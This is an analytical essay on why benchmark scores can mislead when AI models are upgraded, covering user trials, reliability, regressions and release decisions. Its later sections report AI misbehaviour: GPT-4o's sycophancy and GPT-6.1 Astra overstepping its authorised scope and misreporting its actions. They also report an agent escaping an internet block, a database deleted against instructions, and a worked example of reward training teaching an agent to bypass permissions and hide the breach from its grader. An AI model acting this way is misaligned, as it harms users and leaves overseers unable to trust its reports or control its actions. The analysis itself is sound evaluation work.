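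The trial ran from August to October 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the ChatGPT model it tested. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that current models are significantly better at health questions, and cited internal data on hallucinations and on errors in urgent situations. A family doctor who co-authored the trial replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily help the many users in the trial who went wrong after receiving a correct suggestion, though OpenAI's data may well be right about the models' own mistakes. A Stanford researcher whom CNA interviewed raised a fairer doubt, that people may describe a made-up illness differently from their own.

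Users with medical training seem to gain much more than the public. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On one case, a disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Perhaps trained users know which details to pass on and can recognise a good suggestion. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 doctors working on skin conditions, with a model that gave wrong answers or citations on some questions. The doctors became more accurate overall but sometimes relied on the model when they shouldn't have. A model may therefore greatly improve a clinic's work even if it is of little use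 to the public.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Most used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. At the time, according to METR, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

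Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. This is a problem for a release process that relies on A/B tests, because users' ratings can reflect a benefit that doesn't exist.

### Work that the model doesn't do

Even when a model does its own part well, the rest of the job can limit the benefit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The three generations of tools they studied were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. With all three in use, the increases were:

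| Stage of the work | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The researchers attribute this pattern to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. They model each stage as combining the output of the previous stage, $A$, with human effort, $H$. How easily one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. If the two inputs have equal weights, which is only an illustrative choice, the output is

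$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

When $A$ and human effort both equal 1, output is also 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling $A$ raises output by 21%, and no increase in $A$ can raise it by more than 26%. A coding model could double its output again and the team would still release software at almost the same rate, because releases would already be limited by how much the reviewers could check.

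The researchers found that more new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Low quality could explain this, but so could the time people take to discover new apps, and we can't tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit may lie.

The study wasn't an experiment, though the adopters had not been pulling ahead before they started using the tools, and the researchers used the same method to check against tools that don't use AI. A general rise in releases could still account for part of the 30%. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that Python packages created after ChatGPT's launch averaged 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014. But the average had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI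 coding tools existed.

Bottlenecks don't make a better model worse. They do mean that a gain in score can overstate what users lose while a release waits.

### Whether the gains carry over

The studies so far mostly concern the gap between benchmark scores and real-world work for one set of models. Evidence from successive models is more useful for assessing premise 2, and it is more favourable to benchmarks.

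METR's code reviews cover three upgrades to Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the study's 95 bug reports and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51. Maintainers also accepted far more of the newer model's fixes, so the higher score was a good guide. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because many of the additional passes were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only 63, but its main improvement was in code quality. By test scores, the upgrade to Opus 4 was three times as large as the upgrade to Sonnet 4.5, though the maintainers would probably have disagreed.

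METR also estimated that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between scores and acceptance rates is well established, but these data are too imprecise to show whether it is growing.

A benchmark's main score can hide an improvement as well as exaggerate one. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how models sort reports of patient safety incidents, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both judged incidents accurately. But GPT-5.5 was much better at escalating ambiguous cases, which GPT-5 almost entirely failed to do. A hospital might value that improvement more than several points of accuracy.

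The follow-up to the 2025 trial of developers is weak evidence of real progress. METR (2026) began the new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the original trial and 4% for the 47 newcomers, but both confidence intervals include no effect (from 38% less time to 9% more and from 15% less to 9% more, respectively).

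METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. Others declined to take part because they didn't want to give up AI for half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. Benchmark scores rose fast over that period, but the tools also changed as more developers began to use agents, so the gain can't be attributed to better models alone.

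Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by a further 20%. The effects on coding activity also followed the timing of major model launches, as one would expect if better models were responsible. So large improvements between generations do seem to reach users, though much reduced.

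That is less help to a developer whose new model leads by a few points. In the Oxford trial, the three models scored differently when tested alone, and it is possible to see how far those leads survived contact with users:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Average number of relevant conditions in users' answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
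| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |

Llama 3 scored 8.4 points higher than Command R+ when tested alone but 6.2 points lower in conversation. People using Llama 3 did slightly better than those using Command R+, but not as well as those using GPT-4o. The intervals overlap, so chance may explain much of the change in ranking. Still, nobody could have predicted from the scores alone which of these models would help people most.

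A developer can find out directly by randomly assigning people either the new model or its predecessor for a realistic task and measuring what they achieve with it. Such a trial needn't be expensive. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in all, and collected their data in under eight weeks.

Such a trial is less sensitive than a benchmark, however. With 600 responses per group, as at Oxford, and about 35% of them correct, a true difference would have to be about eight percentage points to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. Detecting a five-point difference would take nearly 1,500 responses per group. A developer can afford to run trials of that size for a few important uses, such as health questions, but not for everything people do with a chatbot.

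## Why a more accurate system can remain unreliable

Under Premise 2, a higher-scoring model will also be more dependable. A benchmark score is an average over tasks, often from a single attempt at each. It doesn't show how much the results would change on a second attempt or how bad the failures are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure these things separately for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and found four recurring concerns.

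Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. An airline's agent that approves a refund on three tries out of five and refuses it on the other two is inconsistent, whichever answer is right. Robustness is whether the agent still performs well after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request, a date in another format or a tool that times out. Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to when it will fail. Safety is whether the agent breaks rules while doing ordinary work, and how much harm that could do, which is a narrower meaning than in a developer's safety evaluations.

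The researchers average the first three into an overall score and report safety separately, because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score partly shares this weakness because it combines how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the violations are. An agent that commits minor violations (weight 0.25) in 8% of tasks gets the same score, 0.98, as one that commits severe violations (weight 1) in 2% of tasks.

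### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose an agent succeeds at task $t$ with probability $p_t$. Its outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a related measure, the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ tries at a task. Coding researchers had mostly used the chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the first measure is $p^k$ and the second is $1-(1-p)^k$. A benchmark averages either measure over its tasks.

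Two agents can both score 90% on a benchmark even if one always fails the same tenth of the tasks and the other fails each task at random one time in ten.

| | Always fails the same tenth | Fails any task one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| At least one success in five tries | 90% | 99.999% |
| Success in all five tries | 90% | 59% |

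The first agent is usually easier to deploy. Once testers know what the failing tasks have in common, the developer can send those tasks to a person. Engineers can also reproduce each fault and confirm the fix. With the second agent, a successful test doesn't show that the next attempt at the same task will succeed, so someone has to check every result.

This advantage depends on recognising the failing tasks in advance. If they look like all the others, users will run into them just as often, and trying again won't help. The second agent is better where failed attempts do little harm and are easy to detect. For example, if a program can test its code, the agent can make five attempts and keep one that works, but it can't discard a refund it has already paid.

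Real agents fall between these extremes. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single try, but only 25% on all eight tries. If it had the same 61% chance at every task, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. Its failures were therefore partly concentrated on certain tasks, but it could do many others only some of the time.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured the same thing with newer models. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Programs check the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. Each model tried each task twenty times:

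| Model | Average success on one try | Success in all twenty tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-6 Astra has a slightly lower average score than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Yet the number of tasks Astra completed on every attempt was more than twice Sol's. A developer who looked only at the average would have undervalued the upgrade and thought Astra about as good as Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

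A system can get the same benchmark score on a second run and still be unreliable on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks with previously recorded results and found that the average score barely changed because new successes and new failures cancelled out. Across five repeats of 87 tasks, an agent passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time.

### Errors over a long task

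Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). It would need to get about 99.9% of steps right to complete nine out of ten such tasks. The same effect can be a reason to upgrade, since raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% nearly triples the completion rate, from 13% to 37%.

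This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested these assumptions in *APIFlow-Bench*, using chains of up to 20 software tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 94.9% of the single tasks, which would predict 35% on the 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7% of them. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which didn't check every intermediate step. The researchers also think that a model that handles the early parts of a job tends to handle the later ones. The calculation therefore underestimated the model's success, although success did fall on longer jobs.

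METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it should complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it should complete four times in five. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the same ratio would give an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes. This is a rough estimate, since METR (2026) later found that many reasonable changes to its statistical model would shorten recent 50% horizons and often lengthen the 80% ones.

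The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which is good evidence that upgrades make models more dependable on tasks of a given length. At the 2025 paper's doubling time of about seven months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon.

But both are averages over tasks, so neither measures consistency. A model could succeed at half of all two-hour tasks because it can always do half of them, or because it has an even chance at each. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and varied on the rest. A 99% horizon would be closer to what many businesses need, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

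### What two years of upgrades changed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. The second benchmark, τ-bench, includes 50 airline customer-service tasks, but they used only 26 because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

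Each agent did every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words. They gave the agents five rewordings of each task, written like hurried messages with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they injected faults into 20% of tool calls or changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for rule violations.

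Newer models' confidence matched their actual success rate more closely, especially in Anthropic's models. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most capable model from each company complied best. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents handled tool failures and format changes well, but rewording made several models much less accurate on GAIA.

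The gain in calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, also does not necessarily help users find errors. The second agent in the example could report 90% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but its user would not know which tenth of its work to check. The researchers also measured whether agents were more confident when they were right. This ability generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. Even on τ-bench, for most models, selecting the answers in which the agent was most confident worked no better than selecting at random.

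Some of the flat trend may come from how the study measures consistency. Suppose a model always solves 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, while its replacement always solves the same 70% and solves each of the others half the time. The score rises from 70% to 85% and the replacement does no worse on any task, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.70. Similarly, some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, and the researchers suspect this is because they reliably failed. The share of tasks solved in all five tries would rise slightly in the example, from 70% to 71%, so it is the better measure for comparing a model with its predecessor.

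Other features of the design probably made the agents look more reliable than they were. With only five runs, an agent can seem consistent by luck. The second agent's true consistency is 0.64, but five runs would give an estimate of about 0.71 on average. The fault test was also milder than it sounds, because the researchers' software could retry a failed call up to three times. Under the settings in their appendix, only about 2% of calls would have still failed after the retries. The researchers add that an agent may need some randomness in word choice to reach its best accuracy, in which case their tests might overestimate its reliability.

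The study also covers only 26 tasks from τ-bench, so a single task is worth almost four percentage points and small differences between models on that benchmark aren't meaningful. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one harness per benchmark and that GPT-4o can misjudge whether an agent broke a rule. The study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, which did comparatively well on Thinkingbox.

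### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

As long as models make mistakes, reliability needs its own tests, because two models with the same score can fail in very different ways and only one of them may be fit to deploy. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues respond to the argument that reliability will come with capability. They say this is true only in the limit of perfect accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and that current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks. They expect this to last because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

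It is possible to say more exactly how much a score leaves open. For a given average score $a$, the least consistent agent is one with the same chance of success at every task. Outcome consistency therefore can't fall below $(2a-1)^2$, and the rate of success in five independent tries can't fall below $a^5$:

| Average score | Lowest possible consistency | Possible range for success in all five tries |
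|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 8% to 60% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% to 80% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 59% to 90% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% to 99% |

The objection is therefore nearly right for tasks that a model almost always completes, but quite wrong for tasks that it completes 60% of the time. Wan and colleagues' results give it some support. On their benchmark, where average scores were high, the leading models' rates of success in all five tries were only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average scores. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was 26.3 points. On the harder tasks in Thinkingbox, the rate of success in all twenty tries was about 11 points below the average score for GPT-6 Astra and 40 points below it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

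A benchmark score of 99% limits how much an agent's results can vary when it repeats the same tasks. But the agent could still do badly when users phrase requests differently, and the score doesn't limit how much damage the remaining 1% of failures can do. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant made by Replit, a software company, deleted a live database against its instructions. A benchmark that only counts successes would record this as one failed task, the same as a formatting mistake.

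### When a person checks the output

How reliable an agent needs to be depends heavily on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code they suggest. A poor suggestion wastes some of the programmer's time. An agent that works alone has no such check, so one that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Some uses don't need consistency, such as brainstorming, where a tool should produce different ideas each time.

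Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket to fly to a family funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages. An employee who read the answer before it went out could have caught the mistake.

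Human reviewers also miss errors, as the doctors did when they sometimes relied on a model's wrong answers. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, 2% of the work still goes out wrong. An agent working alone would have to succeed 98% of the time to do as well.

People also tend to supervise a model less as it improves. Suppose a company's model gets 10% of tasks wrong, and human review reduces the share that goes out wrong to 2%. If the company upgrades to a model that gets only 5% wrong and stops reviewing its work, the share that goes out wrong rises to 5%, even though the new model makes half as many mistakes. A developer can't fully control how customers use its model, but it can publish how often the model succeeds on every one of several tries, and test it to a higher standard before offering it for unsupervised work.

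## How an upgrade can get worse in ways its scores do not show

Premise 3 is that nothing the benchmarks leave out has become worse. Losses can also go unnoticed on tasks a benchmark includes, because its score is an average and can rise even when the new model fails at tasks its predecessor could do. Engineers use the term "regression" for anything the old version did well and the new one does worse.

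### Tasks gained and tasks lost

A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If a new model has $G$ positive flips and $L$ negative flips on a benchmark of $n$ tasks, its score changes by

$$a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}} = \frac{G-L}{n}$$

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and a new model passes 90 that its predecessor failed but fails 40 that its predecessor passed. The score rises from 80% to 85%. By the question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends, the lead is about 4.4 standard errors, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But if users send ten million requests a day, and those requests resemble the benchmark's tasks, the upgrade will fix 900,000 requests a day and break 400,000 that used to work.

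Nobody could work out the 400,000 from the two scores. A model that goes from 80% to 85% on 1,000 tasks may have lost none of the tasks the old model got right, or as many as 150, which is every task it now fails. The losses can also fall on a small group of people. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks are in Welsh and the old model got 40 of them right, the new model could fail all 50. Its score in Welsh would then drop from 80% to zero while the average rose by five points.

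An AI system that loses an ability can do more harm than one that never had it, because people have come to rely on that ability. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They recruited people online to make a series of decisions with advice from a simulated AI system. Participants gradually learned when the advice tended to be wrong and overrode it in those cases. The researchers then replaced the system with a more accurate one. Where the new system made mistakes that the old one had not, people kept trusting it, and person and system together could do worse than before the upgrade.

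The same researchers proposed a compatibility score, which is the share of the old system's correct answers that the new one also gets right. In the example above, it is 760 out of 800, or 95%. *Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2021 paper on image classifiers by Yan, Xiong and colleagues, instead uses the negative flip rate, which is lost tasks as a share of all tasks, or 4% in the example. Existing customers would probably want the compatibility score, since it estimates the chance that something that works today will still work after the update.

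Yan and colleagues also reduced the losses by training the new classifier to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one had classified correctly. But a model that copies its predecessor too closely has less room to improve on it, and Bansal and colleagues had already found that developers may have to give up some accuracy to keep an update compatible.

Language models have the same problem. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues replaced the base model underneath systems fine-tuned for particular tasks and found negative flips across a range of tasks and models, even when they kept the fine-tuning procedure the same. An additional training step cut the flips by up to 40%, for example in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so most remained.

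A new version of a model can fail at a task the old one handled because of something as minor as formatting. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same coding problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in extra formatting marks. A customer's software that ran the answers directly would have stopped working, even though the newer model hadn't necessarily become worse at programming.

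Some negative flips happen by chance. A model that succeeds at a task with probability $p$ will pass on one run and fail on the next with probability $p(1-p)$. The agent in the previous section that failed any task one time in ten would show about 90 negative flips in 1,000 tasks when compared with an exact copy of itself. A developer therefore has to run both versions several times and look for tasks where the success rate fell by more than the variation between runs of the old model would explain. In the worked example, the old model might have failed some of the 400,000 failed requests too on another run.

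Benchmarking requires a set of tasks and a rule for what counts as a correct answer. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model became worse at something its release tests did not score.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

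OpenAI had good reason to try this because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory seemed to make the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

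An example with invented numbers shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can either point out the problems or praise the plan. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer leads by

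$$0.3(1-w) - 0.5w = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

Training favours candour as long as $w$ is below 0.375. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.25 and two separate adjustments each add 0.1. Either one alone raises it to 0.35, so training still favours candour. Together they raise it to 0.45, and training favours flattery. Engineers who tested the adjustments one at a time would have found nothing wrong with either.

The merged model then went through the checks described in the first section. The offline evaluations generally looked good, especially those that tested behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company was also researching related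 problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made any of that research part of the release process.

OpenAI described the decision as whether to withhold an update with positive test results solely because of subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing the favourable response from users, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, and the test counted those ratings among its measures, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on tests designed to find other faults. Before deciding, OpenAI could have asked the testers to spend another week working out what felt wrong, and given them enough conversations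 about personal matters to find it.

The decision was somewhat defensible at the time. Interconnects pointed out that odd models are common in development, and OpenAI expected this update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. With that many users, even a subtle change in how a model responds to an angry or frightened person affects a great many conversations.

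The two-day rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, because it might harm people's mental health or lead them to rely too much on the model emotionally. Late on Sunday, it removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a sudden switch could have caused new faults.

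The update was in general use for about three days before the first fix and about four before the old version was fully back. Recovery was fast because the predecessor had been kept ready, but the rollback couldn't undo the effects of advice people had already taken.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on what went wrong. In the first, published within days, the company blamed training that "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. The second account also covered the review process, and most of the promises in it concern the steps between training and release. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to the review process, give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It would also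 let volunteers try a model before launch in some cases, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

A test for sycophancy protects against repeating the same mistake. OpenAI's commitment to block launches over bad behaviour, even on qualitative evidence, is broader because it could apply to a fault the company has no test for. It is also harder to keep, because each time the company must weigh a measured gain against somebody's judgement. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had to make such a decision about a far more capable model.

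### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle more complex work with less human help, in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release. Most of the public information about the reasons comes from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who spoke to the newspaper.

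The new model was better than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the improvement Jain named was in "model laziness", a tendency to slacken when a task becomes difficult. Jain isn't reported to have claimed that the model won on every benchmark. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that beat its predecessor on every benchmark but had a serious fault, though the company did turn down a real gain.

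One fault concerned authorised scope, the actions that a user or developer has permitted an AI agent to take. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, and it used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. The other fault was in how it reported on its work. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

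Overstepping permission and reporting poorly are worse together than separately. If an agent oversteps its permission but reports it, the user can often undo the damage. When an agent stays within its limits but writes poor reports, the user loses time and perhaps trust. An agent with both faults could change a customer's records without permission and then write a report that gives nobody a reason to check.

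GPT-6 Astra had also set a fairly high standard. In the test described in the first section, it never went beyond its authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol often did. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have reversed some of this recent progress in models that people were already using for unsupervised work.

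The predecessor's record had flaws, however. Six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation, which involve tampering with software that the real target depends on. So the upgrade from Sol to Astra greatly improved results in one test of staying within limits but worsened them in another, and a single figure for "scope" would have hidden one of these changes.

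By this time OpenAI had tests for such problems, though it had no comparable tests for sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and an automatic reviewer, whether it deceives users about code or about a search tool that has stopped working, and whether it misbehaves in realistic workplaces. It also describes a simulation, based on employees' use of Codex, that forecasts misbehaviour after release. If OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, as Jain's remarks suggest, the safety team could inform the decision with a comparison between the model and its predecessor on a specific fault, whereas the testers of GPT-4o could only report an impression.

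"For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The wording suggests a narrow failure, but outsiders can't judge how narrow because accounts of the interview describe kinds of misbehaviour without giving rates. OpenAI kept the underlying model. It planned to give the model more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

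The company was also under unusual pressure. In July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 September, an agent in training had got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether OpenAI would have been as strict in a quieter month. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release the model then. Anthropic released a new model on the day the news broke, and OpenAI's developer conference was the next day.

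### How persistence turns into overreach

An attempt to fix either laziness or overreach in an agent can produce the other, because both faults concern what the agent does when it gets stuck.

Consider an agent that has to compile a report and finds that it isn't allowed to open one of the databases it needs. It can stop and ask, or it can look for a way round, such as a password that someone left in a file. Suppose that in training a finished report earns a reward of 1 and stopping to ask earns $s$. The workaround succeeds with probability $q$. With probability $d$, whoever grades the attempt notices the breach and subtracts a penalty $c$. On average, training then favours the workaround when

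$$q - dc > s$$

With $q = 0.7$, $d = 0.25$ and $c = 2$, the workaround is worth 0.2. If stopping earns 0.3, the model learns to ask. If the engineers then decide that it gives up too easily and cut the reward for stopping to 0.1, it learns to go around the permission rules, even though the rules and the penalty have not changed.

The inequality also suggests why the model's reports might become less honest at the same time, since the penalty applies only when the grader notices the breach. If the grader reads the model's own account of its work, leaving the password out of that account lowers $d$ and raises the expected reward. Rewarding finished work while relying on the model's description of how it finished is enough to teach the model this, even if nobody deliberately rewards dishonesty.

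This explanation is simplified, and it isn't known whether OpenAI's training went wrong in exactly this way. It fits Mint's account, which describes a choice between making the model more persistent and making sure that it didn't take unsafe or unauthorised actions. It also resembles what happened to GPT-4o. In both cases the developer rewarded something that usually accompanies good work, which was user approval for GPT-4o and task completion for the other model, and the model got better at earning that reward in situations where it no longer reflected good work.

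Engineers can partly avoid the trade-off. They can reward a justified stop more than a lazy one, if the grader can tell the two apart, and they can check the agent's actual commands instead of its summary, which raises $d$. A heavier penalty alone has no effect on breaches that nobody sees. These measures take effort, and a benchmark that checks only the final report would give the developer no reason to make it, since the agent that used the password scores higher than the one that asked.

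### What got worse in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after cancelling its predecessor. The company had paused training of its most capable systems after the 20 September incident. It had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access (Bloomberg, 2026).

Besides the two benchmarks of professional work mentioned in the first section, the new model also beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work done through a command line. It scored 9 percentage points higher at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company also cut token prices for developers by 20% and claimed that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow users' templates more closely.

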